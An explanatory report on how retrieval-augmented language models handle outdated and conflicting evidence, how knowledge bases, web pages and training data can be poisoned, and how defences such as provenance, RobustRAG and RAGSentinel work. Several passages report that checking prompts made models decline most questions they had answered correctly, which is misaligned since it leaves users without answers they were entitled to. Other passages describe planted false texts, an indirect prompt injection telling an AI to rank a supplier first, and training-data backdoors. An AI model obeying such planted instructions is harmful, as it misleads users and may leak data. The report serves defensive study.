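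Ranking the right page higher may not be enough. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) put the right page first in the search results for about 25 difficult questions, but the models often didn't open it. Accuracy was 51 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22 points higher for Nemotron when the prompt contained the decisive passage rather than an unhelpful one. Even so, Nemotron used up its search allowance without answering in 19 of 51 attempts.

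### How the old answer survives

Walters and colleagues examined the internal states of three open models to find out why some models still gave the old answer when given the retrieved page. They used a technique called the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at any layer into scores for possible next words, as if that layer were the last.

Each prompt listed four facts about a player, including the old club, and asked for the current one. A second version added the player's up-to-date Wikipedia page. For the footballer Anthony Gordon, adding the page raised Barcelona's score in Qwen3 8B by 15.6 at one late layer and lowered Newcastle United's by 6.0. The model correctly answered Barcelona.

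The averages over the upper third of the layers show what went wrong in other cases. The scores are comparable only within a model.

| Model | Final answer | Cases | Change in current club's score | Change in old club's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Current club | 40 | +9.5 | −7.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Old club | 13 | +3.4 | −2.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Current club | 62 | +19.0 | −21.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Old club | 9 | +5.7 | −0.5 |
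| gpt-oss-20b | Current club | 23 | +2.3 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Old club | 34 | +0.9 | −0.8 |

When a model gave the old answer, the page still raised the current club's score, but by less than when the model gave the current one. The page also lowered the old club's score, but not enough for the current club to win. In Qwen and gpt-oss, the current club was typically ahead in some of the upper layers before the old club overtook it near the end.

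The prompts named the old club, so support for it came partly from the text and not only from the weights. The result applies best to questions that contain an outdated claim, as the PayPal question did. The researchers didn't alter the internal states to see whether the answer changed, so the result describes the failure but doesn't show what causes it.

An outdated answer earlier in a conversation can have a similar effect. Pagadala and colleagues gave each model passages containing the right answer, with and without a confident wrong answer it had given earlier. The wrong answer lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16 points. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 33 points for Nemotron and 13 for gpt-oss-120b. Someone who doubts an answer should therefore ask again in a new conversation, without repeating the old answer.

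Facts that change may be especially hard to correct with retrieved evidence. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the most consistent sign that a passage would fail to change a model's answer was that the fact changes over time or is disputed.

### Failures on rapidly evolving knowledge

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 144 harder questions with fast-changing answers, taken from three existing datasets. Many of the questions require facts from several pages. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%.

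They then traced the errors of these two models. After setting aside cases where the reference answer or the marking was wrong, they ran two tests on each failure:

1. Check whether the search results included the necessary pages or others with the same information. If they didn't, decide whether the model had searched for the wrong thing or the search engine had failed to return the pages.
2. Run the model again with only the necessary pages. If it still fails, it can't interpret the evidence. If it succeeds, add the other search results. If it now fails, those results distracted it.

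For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the failures involved problems using the evidence and 27.8% involved problems finding it. For Gemini, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Each pair adds up to more than 100% because one failure can involve both kinds of problem. The main problem was distraction by conflicting pages, though misinterpretation became more common on the harder datasets.

These percentages probably overstate how often better reading alone would have fixed the answer. The second test supplies any pages the search missed, so the reading failures it counts can involve evidence the model didn't have the first time.

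In a controlled test with fixed pages, outdated pages reduced accuracy less than might be expected. GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly with only the necessary pages and 64.6% with outdated ones added. Accuracy fell to 55.6% when the extra pages also included answers to slightly different questions, such as a figure for the United States when the question asked about the world. Many of these pages were newer than the right one, so picking the latest page didn't work. The models relied heavily on page dates, and accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the researchers swapped the dates of outdated and correct pages.

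Both studies found that models often fail to use available evidence, but they give different reasons. Walters and colleagues, who asked mostly for single facts, found that models stopped too early, while Hu and colleagues found that other pages misled models asked for combinations of facts. The first test by Hu and colleagues also counts a page as found if it appeared in the results, even if the model never opened it, so it can't identify unread pages. Opening more pages should help with a simple question about a chief executive, but on a complicated question it may also add distractions.

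### Trusting a wrong passage

Models can also make the opposite error and abandon a correct answer because a passage contradicts it. *HealthContradict* (2025), a test on medical questions, defines a rate for each error. Over-reliance on parametric knowledge measures how often an answer that was wrong without a passage stays wrong when the model reads a correct one. Vulnerability to misleading context measures how often a correct answer becomes wrong when the model reads a wrong passage.

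A general instruction to trust passages more, or less, tends to reduce one error and increase the other. Suppose the passage and the weights disagree, one of them is right, and the passage is right in a share p of cases. If the model follows the passage with the same probability f whether it is right or wrong, then

error rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

If the passage is right for 900 of 1,000 such questions, a model that follows right and wrong passages alike 98% of the time rejects 18 correct passages and accepts 98 wrong ones, for a total of 116 errors. An instruction that lowers that rate to 80% would make the model accept only 80 wrong passages but reject 180 correct ones, raising the total to 260. If the passage were right for only 300 questions, the same instruction would reduce the total from 692 errors to 620. To reduce both kinds of error, the model has to get better at telling right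 passages from wrong ones.

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer from memory. The models switched to a passage's answer 75.4% of the time when the passage was false, and 29.3% of the time when it was true but about the wrong year, place or person. Adding the correct passage nearly eliminated the errors caused by true passages, but false passages still misled the models 38.1% of the time when placed before the correct one and 3.9% when placed after it.

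Telling the models to use only passages that applied to the question, and otherwise to decline to answer, halved the errors from passages about the wrong year, place or person. But the models declined 78% of those questions, most of which they had previously answered correctly. Accuracy with the correct passage alone also fell, from 98.7% to 91.3%.

Asking a model to check a passage can also make its answers worse. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) compared a prompt that let models weigh the passage against their own knowledge with one that told them to check the passage and then either answer from it or decline. On events from before the models' cutoffs, o4-mini accepted 33.9% of false passages with the first prompt and 87.0% with the checking prompt. GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer. Much of the harm came from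 another part of the checking prompt, which gave the passage priority over the model's own knowledge.

A third prompt warned of misleading passages and told the models to put their own knowledge first. It restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers lost to false passages. But these questions were about dated events, such as whom President Biden picked for a post in December 2020, so a correct answer in the weights couldn't go out of date. If the question were who runs Halden Pumps now, the same instruction would make a model more likely to answer Berg, the name in its weights.

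Training can also make a model disregard evidence. In *Resist and Update* (2026), a model trained only to resist pressure to change its answers resisted every time in tests with new wordings, but it changed its answer in response to evidence only 1% of the time.

### Checking that the model used the evidence

Some common checks have measured effects, but the evidence is uneven:

| Check | How to do it | What researchers measured |
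|---|---|---|
| Make the model read the page | Reject answers if the log shows no opened page, or have the software put the page in the prompt | Putting the page in the prompt cut outdated answers sharply. None of these studies tested a rule that forces models to open pages. |
| State today's date | Begin the question "As of 5 December 2026" | A large effect on answers from memory |
| Restate the question after reading | Add the full question below the text of each opened page | It corrected 41 of 157 failures |
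| Compare the citation with the answer | Look for the stated name or number on the cited page | The cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers and 6 of 694 current ones |
| Test on facts known to have changed | Ask questions whose old and new answers are both known | It measures the error rate but doesn't lower it |

Models can know a newer fact but give the older one unless the question includes a date. The best evidence for this comes from Vietnam, which reduced its 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province an old address belonged to, without giving them documents. At least 20 models knew about the reform, but 14 of them gave only the new province for at most 11% of questions without a date. Adding a date raised this to as much as 100%. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested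 four small models on the names of office holders. Where a model knew both names but preferred the older one, adding a date led it to give the newer name in 61% to 81% of cases.

The position of the date affects how often models give outdated answers. Many developers put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. With the date there and reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for at least 68% of addresses. Moving the date into the question with the words "as of" lowered GPT-6's rate of such answers by 74 percentage points.

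Dates help less when the model has to choose between passages. When small models that didn't know about the reform received both an old and a new passage, 14% to 30% of their answers were outdated, and labelling the passages with dates reduced this by at most 4 percentage points. The PayPal prompt also began with the date, and Luna still gave the old answer. Stating the date takes almost no effort, but the developer still needs to filter out expired passages.

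Walters and colleagues tested restating the question on a task where the model had to find the one outdated statement in a short list. Restating corrected between 4.5% of failures for Gemma and 57.1% for Gemma with reasoning, although the second figure comes from only seven failures. They retested only the questions the models had got wrong. The models might have answered some of those correctly on any second attempt, and restating the question could also make previously correct answers wrong.

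Comparing an answer with the page it cites is a good way to detect outdated answers. In the test with 33 outdated answers and 694 current ones, this check would have flagged 27 of the outdated answers and 6 of the current ones. However, people confirmed every contradiction in that study, and automatic checks may be less accurate. The check also misses answers that cite an outdated page, as Luna did with PayPal, so it should include the date of the cited page.

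A test on changed facts should also include unchanged facts, and both correct and incorrect passages. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a test with only incorrect passages cannot distinguish a model that rejects every passage from one that rejects only the incorrect ones. The tester should report separately how often the model gives outdated answers, accepts incorrect passages and declines to answer. The answer key also needs updating. Hu and colleagues found that 86% of the errors in their reference answers came from facts that had changed since the answers were written.

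When the model fails a test question, the developer can repeat the question as Hu and colleagues did. For Halden Pumps, the developer would first ask it with only the announcement in the prompt. If the model still names Berg, it isn't using the announcement, and the developer can try restating the question or using a stronger model. If the model names Osei but goes back to Berg when the developer puts the old profiles back in the prompt, the old profiles are causing the error, and the developer should filter them out by date.

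## How planted documents steer answers and what reduces the risk

The old profiles of Anna Berg are in the store because nobody removed them. Someone could also plant a false document there to make the model name a different chief executive, recommend a product or repeat propaganda. Researchers call this poisoning, whether the planted text goes into a knowledge base or into training data.

An attacker who can write to the knowledge base, or to a web page that the system searches, can influence the system's answers without access to the model.

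### Being found and being believed

A planted text changes an answer only if the search finds it and the model relies on it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions on three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages from Wikipedia and the web. They picked 100 factual questions per collection, had GPT-4 choose a wrong answer for each question, and planted five texts for each one. When answering from the poisoned collections, GPT-4 gave the chosen wrong answer to 92% to 97% of the questions, and seven other models did so for 88% to 99%.

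Planted texts worked best when they met both conditions, changing 97% of answers on Natural Questions. Texts that the search always found but that didn't state the false answer changed only 3%. Texts that stated it but made up only about half of the retrieved texts changed 69%.

The attacker in these tests can't read the store and needs no access to the model or the search software, but must choose the questions in advance and get five texts into the store for each. The exact wording of the question matters less, since the success rate fell only from 97% to 87% when GPT-4 rephrased questions from the Natural Questions dataset before the search.

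The system passed only five passages to the model for each question, and 96% of them were planted. Passing on more passages weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. In one test with 50 passages, about five of them planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of questions.

An attacker may need only one planted text per question rather than five. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a single-text attack called CorruptRAG, which succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions, depending on the dataset and on which of four OpenAI models answered. The PoisonedRAG method succeeded on 52% to 83% when limited to one text. CorruptRAG exploits models' preference for information that looks recent. A date filter should therefore use the dates in the store's own records, since an attacker can put any date in a planted text.

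All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Some newer ones handle mixed evidence better, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with damaged documents. But in Jeripity Venkata's tests, newer models still nearly always followed a false sentence when it was the only text they were given.

### False content and hidden instructions

Besides false statements like those in the texts above, a planted text can contain instructions to the model. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Suppose a supplier sends Halden Pumps a price list with a passage telling any AI system to rank that supplier first. The prices may all be correct, and the attack works only if the model treats that passage as a request from its user.

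Hidden instructions can do more damage than false statements when the system can take actions. A model that only answers questions might give a bad recommendation, but one that can also send email might forward a confidential file. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists attacks that make a system refuse legitimate questions and attacks that extract private documents from the document store.

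Planted instructions are easier to detect because reference documents rarely contain commands to the reader. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had a language model screen texts for attacks. It caught 95% of the texts with planted instructions, cutting that attack's success rate to 6%, but it caught only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts and wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones. Telling the answering model to ignore instructions in its passages lowered the success rate of planted instructions from 78% to 63%, but one version of CorruptRAG stayed at 94%.

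Screening documents for hidden instructions does little to catch false statements. It also misses some instructions, so a system that reads outside documents shouldn't be able to send messages or change records without a person's approval.

### Planted text on the public web

In the experiments so far, the researchers put the texts into the store themselves. On the open web, an attacker has to publish something and hope a search engine returns it.

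Steering answers with a planted document is sometimes easy. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, described a test in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* in February 2026. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for a personal website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited an invented championship as evidence. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day, while Claude was not.

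The subject made this easier. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody had ever searched for it, so Germain's page had little competition. The result is still a concern because plenty of real questions have few competing pages too. An answer about a small company's safety record or a new supplier's reputation might depend on two or three pages.

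On popular subjects, the weakness is different because searches can repeatedly return the same user-written pages. Deep-research agents break a question into many searches and write a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, gave three open agents 176 questions in 11 groups, on subjects such as investments, antivirus software and restaurants. Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses the agents retrieved led to sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube, where users supply the content. The agents retrieved many of these pages repeatedly, and one agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

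An attacker can therefore add a sentence to an existing popular page, without predicting the question or getting a new page to rank. To measure the effect without altering any real page, the researchers intercepted the search results on their way to the agents and inserted the text there. The chance that a report mentions the promoted item is

P(mention) = P(altered text returned) × P(mention | altered text returned)

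In tests that added as few as 13 words to the search extract of one page, the search returned the altered text in 57% to 76% of runs, and 38% to 51% of the reports from those runs mentioned the planted item. At rates of 65% and 45%, about 29% of all reports would mention it. In one example, an agent recommended a restaurant near Austin that doesn't exist and cited a Reddit page as its source.

The planted text worked even when it was a small part of what the agent read. When the researchers added it to complete Reddit threads, where it made up at most 4% of the words, 30% to 53% of reports still mentioned the item. In a test of 460 questions about dietary supplements, altering a single page made the agents recommend a fake compound 10% of the time. A supplements forum has since changed its moderation after concluding that it was a target.

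Commercial agents may be less vulnerable. The researchers couldn't test them fully, because that would have meant planting text on the live web. They found that 12.1% of the pages cited by Google's Gemini Deep Research were user-generated.

### Why chatbots resisted foreign propaganda

Some governments plant text on a much larger scale. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, aimed at influencing chatbots more than human readers. If volume were enough to steer answers, chatbots should do badly on questions about the stories such networks promote.

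Planted documents mostly don't steer chatbots' answers. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, to write two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025. One question asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed that it had. Six chatbots with web access, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, rejected the false story about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected the question when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled.

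The marking was strict, so an answer that repeated the falsehood counted as a failure even if it added a caveat six paragraphs later. To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures, where an answer didn't challenge the story at all or every relevant link on the first page of results repeated it. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often than either. Microsoft Bing's summaries rejected fewer than half of the false stories, while Google's rejected most of them.

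The test covered only 15 stories, and all the questions were in English. Results may be worse in other languages. In a separate 2026 test, NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach the president. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek repeated a false figure from a Russian state outlet. When NPR asked in English about a petition against the president, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

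The hot-dog and propaganda results are compatible because published sources had contradicted the propaganda stories but not Germain's claim. NPR cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. News reports and fact-checks soon contradict a lie about a famous monastery, while a lie about who runs Halden Pumps might be contradicted by only one press release. The propaganda test is therefore good news for people who ask about major events, but it provides little evidence about obscure subjects, for which a model most needs retrieval.

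### Controlling what enters the store

The most direct defence is to limit who can add documents. This requires listing every route into the store, including the less obvious ones. For example, if software automatically indexes a shared mailbox, anyone who can email that address can add documents to the store.

Researchers have paid little attention to defences at the stage where material enters the store. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 papers on attacks describe attacks that begin at this stage, but only 4 of the 56 papers on defences describe defences that work mainly there.

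Provenance, a record of where each document came from and who added it, lets the system give an official announcement priority over an anonymous upload. It also lets an investigator who finds a planted document trace everything else the same person added. Some proposals use cryptographic signatures so that nobody can alter a document unnoticed. A signature can prove that Halden's press office issued a statement, but not that the statement is true.

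Simple filters that try to remove planted texts by their appearance do badly. Zou and colleagues tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how hard text is for a model to predict, expecting planted text to score higher than ordinary text. The filter couldn't separate the two reliably, because a language model had written most of the planted text in fluent English. Removing exact duplicates had no effect either, since the five texts planted for each question were all different.

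Adding more correct text cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14% when the attack was limited to one planted text per question, but it cut CorruptRAG's only from 97% to about 80%. Removing all user-generated pages blocked the attack on deep-research agents but made their reports worse, because forums are often the best source on how a product holds up after a year of use.

### Answering from each passage separately

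Another defence limits the harm from planted passages that get through. Normally the model reads all the passages together, so one persuasive passage can lead it to discount the others. In RobustRAG, which Xu and colleagues describe, the model answers from each passage separately, so a planted passage can affect only one of the answers that are then combined.

Suppose someone wants the model to say that Clara Voss runs Halden Pumps, and the search returns ten passages. In a simple version of the method, the model answers ten times, and the most common name wins:

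| Retrieved passages | Answers "Osei" | Answers "Voss" | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 planted, 5 that name Osei, 2 off the point | 5 | 3 | 2 | Osei |
| 3 planted, 2 that name Osei, 5 off the point | 2 | 3 | 5 | Voss |
| 10 planted | 0 | 10 | 0 | Voss |

In the first row, the three planted passages lose the vote, however persuasive they are. In the second row, the same number win because most of the genuine passages don't answer the question. This shortage of relevant passages is common. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues examined 50 ordinary questions, most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five.

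In the last row the defence has no effect, because combining answers can't recover a fact that no retrieved passage contains. A user who took agreement as a sign of reliability would trust this answer most. The PoisonedRAG tests came close to this case, with planted texts making up 96% of the retrieved passages.

Answering from each passage separately can also lower accuracy when nobody is attacking. If one passage says that Halden Pumps owns a factory and another says where the factory is, neither passage alone is enough to answer where Halden's factory is. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often need two articles, RobustRAG lowered a small model's accuracy from 73% to 57% without any planted text.

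Voting can also favour outdated facts, even without an attacker. If the search returns nine old profiles of Berg and the announcement of Osei's appointment, Berg wins by nine votes to one. The system should therefore remove expired passages before it counts votes.

### RAGSentinel and its guarantee

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, look for planted passages by their effect on a second model. This second model, the encoder, can be an embedding model like those used for search. The software works as follows:

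1. Give the encoder the question alone and record its internal state, h₀. Then add each passage in turn and record the state hᵢ. The shift that passage i causes is δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀.
2. Discard the parts of the internal state that barely respond to any passage, and cap unusually large shifts.
3. Subtract the average shift. All the passages are about the same subject, and this removes what they have in common.
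4. Find the centre of what remains, and score each passage by its distance from the centre and from its nearest neighbours.
5. Remove the outliers, keep at most half of the passages, and have the main model answer from those.

The centre is a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. A minority of planted passages usually shifts it less than they would shift an average. If seven genuine passages sit at 0 on a line and three planted ones at 10, the average is 3 but the median is 0. If six of the ten are planted, however, the median moves to 10, and the software removes the genuine passages as outliers.

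Quan and colleagues prove that the selected passages will include no planted ones if certain conditions hold. Planted passages must make up less than half of those retrieved. The genuine passages must produce similar shifts, and every planted passage must differ from every genuine one by a sufficient margin. The proof also limits how far the planted passages can move the centre. With k passages, k′ of them planted, the limit is

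k / (k − 2k′) × the largest distance between two genuine passages

For ten passages, this factor is 1.25 if one is planted, 2.5 if three are and 5 if four are. The guarantee therefore requires clearer separation as the number of planted passages approaches half, and it no longer holds when half are planted.

The defender can't check the separation condition for a real question, because that would require knowing which passages are planted. Quan and colleagues say that not every false statement will stand out in this way. They also assume that the attacker can't use the encoder. The encoder can be publicly available, so the defender would have to keep secret which one they use.

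Most of the tests planted one passage among ten. These are the HotpotQA results for Mistral 7B under the PoisonedRAG attack:

| Defence | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | Attacker's answer, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 38% | 60% |
| RobustRAG | 57% | 57% | 30% |
| RAGSentinel | 68% | 63% | 9% |

RAGSentinel roughly doubled the time per question, to about a second, while RobustRAG took more than three seconds. The attack still succeeded less than 14% of the time with two planted passages, but with about four, the model gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. When attackers knew how the method worked but couldn't use the encoder, their success rate on HotpotQA rose only to 11%.

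RAGSentinel reduced accuracy more with another model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 76% to 61% when there was no attack. It might also discard a single new announcement among many old profiles, for the same reason that voting would. Quan and colleagues didn't test outdated passages, so a company should do so before using the method for facts that change.

### What an offline store prevents

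An offline store keeps out text that strangers publish after the owner makes the copy. Neither Germain's article nor a new Reddit comment could have reached a system that reads only Halden's own manuals and announcements. The owner also knows which documents the system can read and can check them before adding them.

An offline copy keeps any false text that was on the page when the owner copied it. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Wikipedia's editors may remove a false sentence within hours, but if the owner copied the page before then, the sentence stays in the offline copy until the next update. The attack works just as well on a fixed copy. With five planted texts per question in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, it succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions.

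Employees can also plant text, and so can outsiders whose documents the company routinely stores. A job application, an invoice or a customer complaint may contain a false statement or a hidden instruction. Halden Pumps could keep such documents in a separate collection and search it only when a question is about them, so that an applicant's letter can't influence an answer about company policy.

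### Whether updating the weights is safer

Training facts into the model instead of retrieving them does not necessarily prevent these attacks. If the training text comes from a web crawl, anyone who can publish a page may be able to contribute to it. Planted text would then affect the model during training rather than at retrieval.

In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents gave a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. As Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Homeopathic Learning*, this number was enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, whatever the amount of clean data. An attacker would need no more poisoned documents in a collection of a billion than in one of 10 million, although their share would fall from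 0.0025% to 0.000025%.

We can't tell from this result how many documents it would take to make a model name Clara Voss, because planting a false fact is different from planting a backdoor. Changing a model's answer about a well-known fact would probably take more documents, because they would compete with every page that gives the right answer, much as old copies of Wikipedia outnumbered the new one in RedPajama. A model also learns little from reading a page once, so one false page is likely to do more harm in a search result than in a large training crawl.

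That protection disappears when a developer uses methods such as PASTA and Active Reading to teach the model specific facts. If a source document is false, the developer's own software will write the repetitions that an attacker would otherwise have to plant. Developers who use these methods should check the source documents at least as carefully as they would check documents for a knowledge base.

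### When clean data strengthens the poison

An update usually includes plenty of clean text, but Clarke and colleagues found that adding it as a precaution can backfire. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

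They found the same effect when the training text contained a more visible hint. They trained the model on 600 requests from Michael, each answered with an outdated name for a bird. At most 10% of the model's later answers to Michael sounded as if they came from the 19th century. After they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, 72% of its answers to Michael did.

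Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't reveal what causes the odd behaviour. The name and the type of task always appear together, and the model mostly links the behaviour to the task, which later conversations don't involve. The clean examples contain the same task without the behaviour, so only the name is left to explain it. In a simplified statistical model, the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary conversation is

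L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same kind of task. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data, 0.37 with 1,000 clean examples of the same kind of task, and 0.76 with 100,000.

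The formula also predicts that clean data makes no difference if q is 0, and general instruction data did produce no German answers. The effect needed roughly 500 poisoned examples among the 100,000 clean ones, and it disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the prompts.

These results come from two small language models and an image classifier, and they concern habits and styles, not facts. Clarke and colleagues didn't test pretraining. Even so, the results undermine the common check of training a test model on each new batch of data separately. A developer who finds nothing wrong that way still doesn't know what the batches will do together, so the test has to use the final mixture. Clarke and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, removing marks that identify an example's source, such as a template used by only one source, since these could act as triggers. A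 developer who does this should keep the provenance records in a separate file, because investigators would need them.

### Detecting and undoing each kind of poisoning

Poisoned stores and poisoned weights differ most in what happens after someone notices a wrong answer:

| | Poisoned knowledge base | Poisoned weights |
|---|---|---|
| When the text takes effect | As soon as the search can find it | After the next training run |
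| What it can change | Answers to questions for which the search returns it | Any answer, but a backdoor only when the trigger appears |
| How to find the cause | Read the passages logged with the wrong answer | Search the training data and compare earlier versions of the model |
| How to undo it | Delete the text and every copy of it | Restore an earlier model, remove the text and train again |
| What may remain | Other planted texts, and answers already given | Poison that was already in the earlier model |

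Suppose an employee of Halden Pumps notices that the assistant has named Clara Voss. If the name came from the store, the company can find the passage that contained it in the log and check the provenance record to see who added it. The company can then delete the passage in minutes, look for others from the same source and correct the answers that relied on it. This works only if the system keeps its logs and someone recognises the wrong answer.

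If the name came from the weights, there is no passage to read. The developer can ask earlier versions of the model the same question to find which update introduced the error, then search that update's training text for the name. Removing the update is quick with LoRA, but it also removes every other fact the update taught. With a backdoor, testing earlier versions may not identify the update, because a test reveals the behaviour only if it happens to include the trigger.

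Retrieval is therefore easier than training to attack on a chosen question, but also easier to inspect and repair. A company that uses retrieval still faces the risk of planted documents in the training data, since the model that reads the passages was trained on a large collection of text that the company can't inspect. Further training on checked facts wouldn't remove that risk. For facts that strangers have a reason to falsify, the evidence favours a store that few people can write to, with dated records and complete logs, rather than live web search or frequent training on web text.

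## How training and retrieval compare on accuracy and cost

To compare training and retrieval fairly, researchers train one copy of a model on a set of documents, let another copy search the same documents, and ask both the same questions. Retrieval was much more accurate in the WikiBigEdit test described earlier, but its store held the test's own questions and answers. In the experiments below, the store holds text that the system has to search and the model has to read. Retrieval was far more accurate in 2023. By 2026, training had caught up on some tests, but at a much higher cost per update.

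### Retrieval's early lead

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues compared the two methods on three models with 7 billion weights each. They collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training cutoffs, and had GPT-4 write 910 questions with four options each. They trained some copies of the models on the raw articles and others on the articles plus ten paraphrases of each passage. To test retrieval, they gave copies without this training up to five passages to read before answering.

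| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Training on the articles | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Training with paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Training with paraphrases, and retrieval | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

Training on the raw articles left Llama 2's accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose with each added paraphrase but remained far below that of retrieval, and the trained models used retrieved passages less well than models without this training.

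The researchers also tested older knowledge, using exam questions on anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory. Retrieval beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons. The margins were mostly a few points, since the models' pretraining data already covered these subjects.

The news test suited retrieval because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage in the store. On the exam questions, the published retrieval scores use whichever number of passages worked best for each model and test, and Ovadia and colleagues found no pattern for choosing that number in advance. The bigger weakness is in the training, which used only ten paraphrases, very few by the standards of later work, and no practice questions. The study shows that retrieval beats light training, but not how it compares with heavy training.

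### EntiGraph: text about how things are related

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried to make the training text more varied than paraphrases. Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps:

1. A language model reads a document and lists the people, places, objects and ideas in it.
2. The model takes two or three items from the list, reads the document again and writes about how those items are related in it.

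Ten items make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so one document can produce 165 texts. A text about Osei and Berg, based on the Halden Pumps announcement, would describe who succeeded whom, and one about Osei and the company would describe his job. The texts present the same facts from several starting points, which a paraphrase doesn't guarantee.

"Synthetic Continued Pretraining" used 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo generated 455 million tokens of text from them, about 350 times as much. After training on this text, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56.22% of 4,609 multiple-choice questions without access to the originals, up from 39.49%. Each doubling of the generated text added roughly the same number of points, whereas repeated paraphrasing soon stopped helping.

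Retrieval still did better than training, which achieved about 80% of the gain that the untrained model got from retrieval. This implies that the untrained model scored about 60% with retrieval. But the trained model did better with retrieval than the untrained one did, the opposite of what Ovadia and colleagues had found.

GPT-4, a much stronger model, wrote the training text, so some of the improvement may have come from its abilities and not from the documents. Yang (2026) raises this doubt in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral thesis that also reports the experiment, and says the experiment wasn't designed to settle it.

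### Synthetic Mixed Training

The first result to put training ahead of a serious retrieval system came in March 2026. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, began by testing existing methods on QuALITY, including EntiGraph and Active Reading, with up to 700 million tokens of generated text. All of them levelled off, and the best finished 4.6% behind retrieval. (This and the other comparisons with retrieval in their paper are relative, so 4.6% of a score of 65 is 3 points.)

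An 8-billion-weight model learned more per token from generated questions with answers than from rewritten documents when a model of the same size wrote both. Using a 70-billion-weight model to write them made the documents much more useful but barely improved the questions and answers.

Lin and colleagues found that training on questions and answers worked less well than Active Reading. Han and colleagues suspect this was because the answers were short and had no explanations. In their own tests, accuracy was poor when they left explanations out.

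Their recipe combines the two:

1. Generate questions about each document, and write an answer to each with a short explanation.
2. Write study texts about the same documents with Active Reading. An extra instruction, called Focal Rewriting, tells the writer to concentrate on one of the generated questions, so that the texts cover more of the document.
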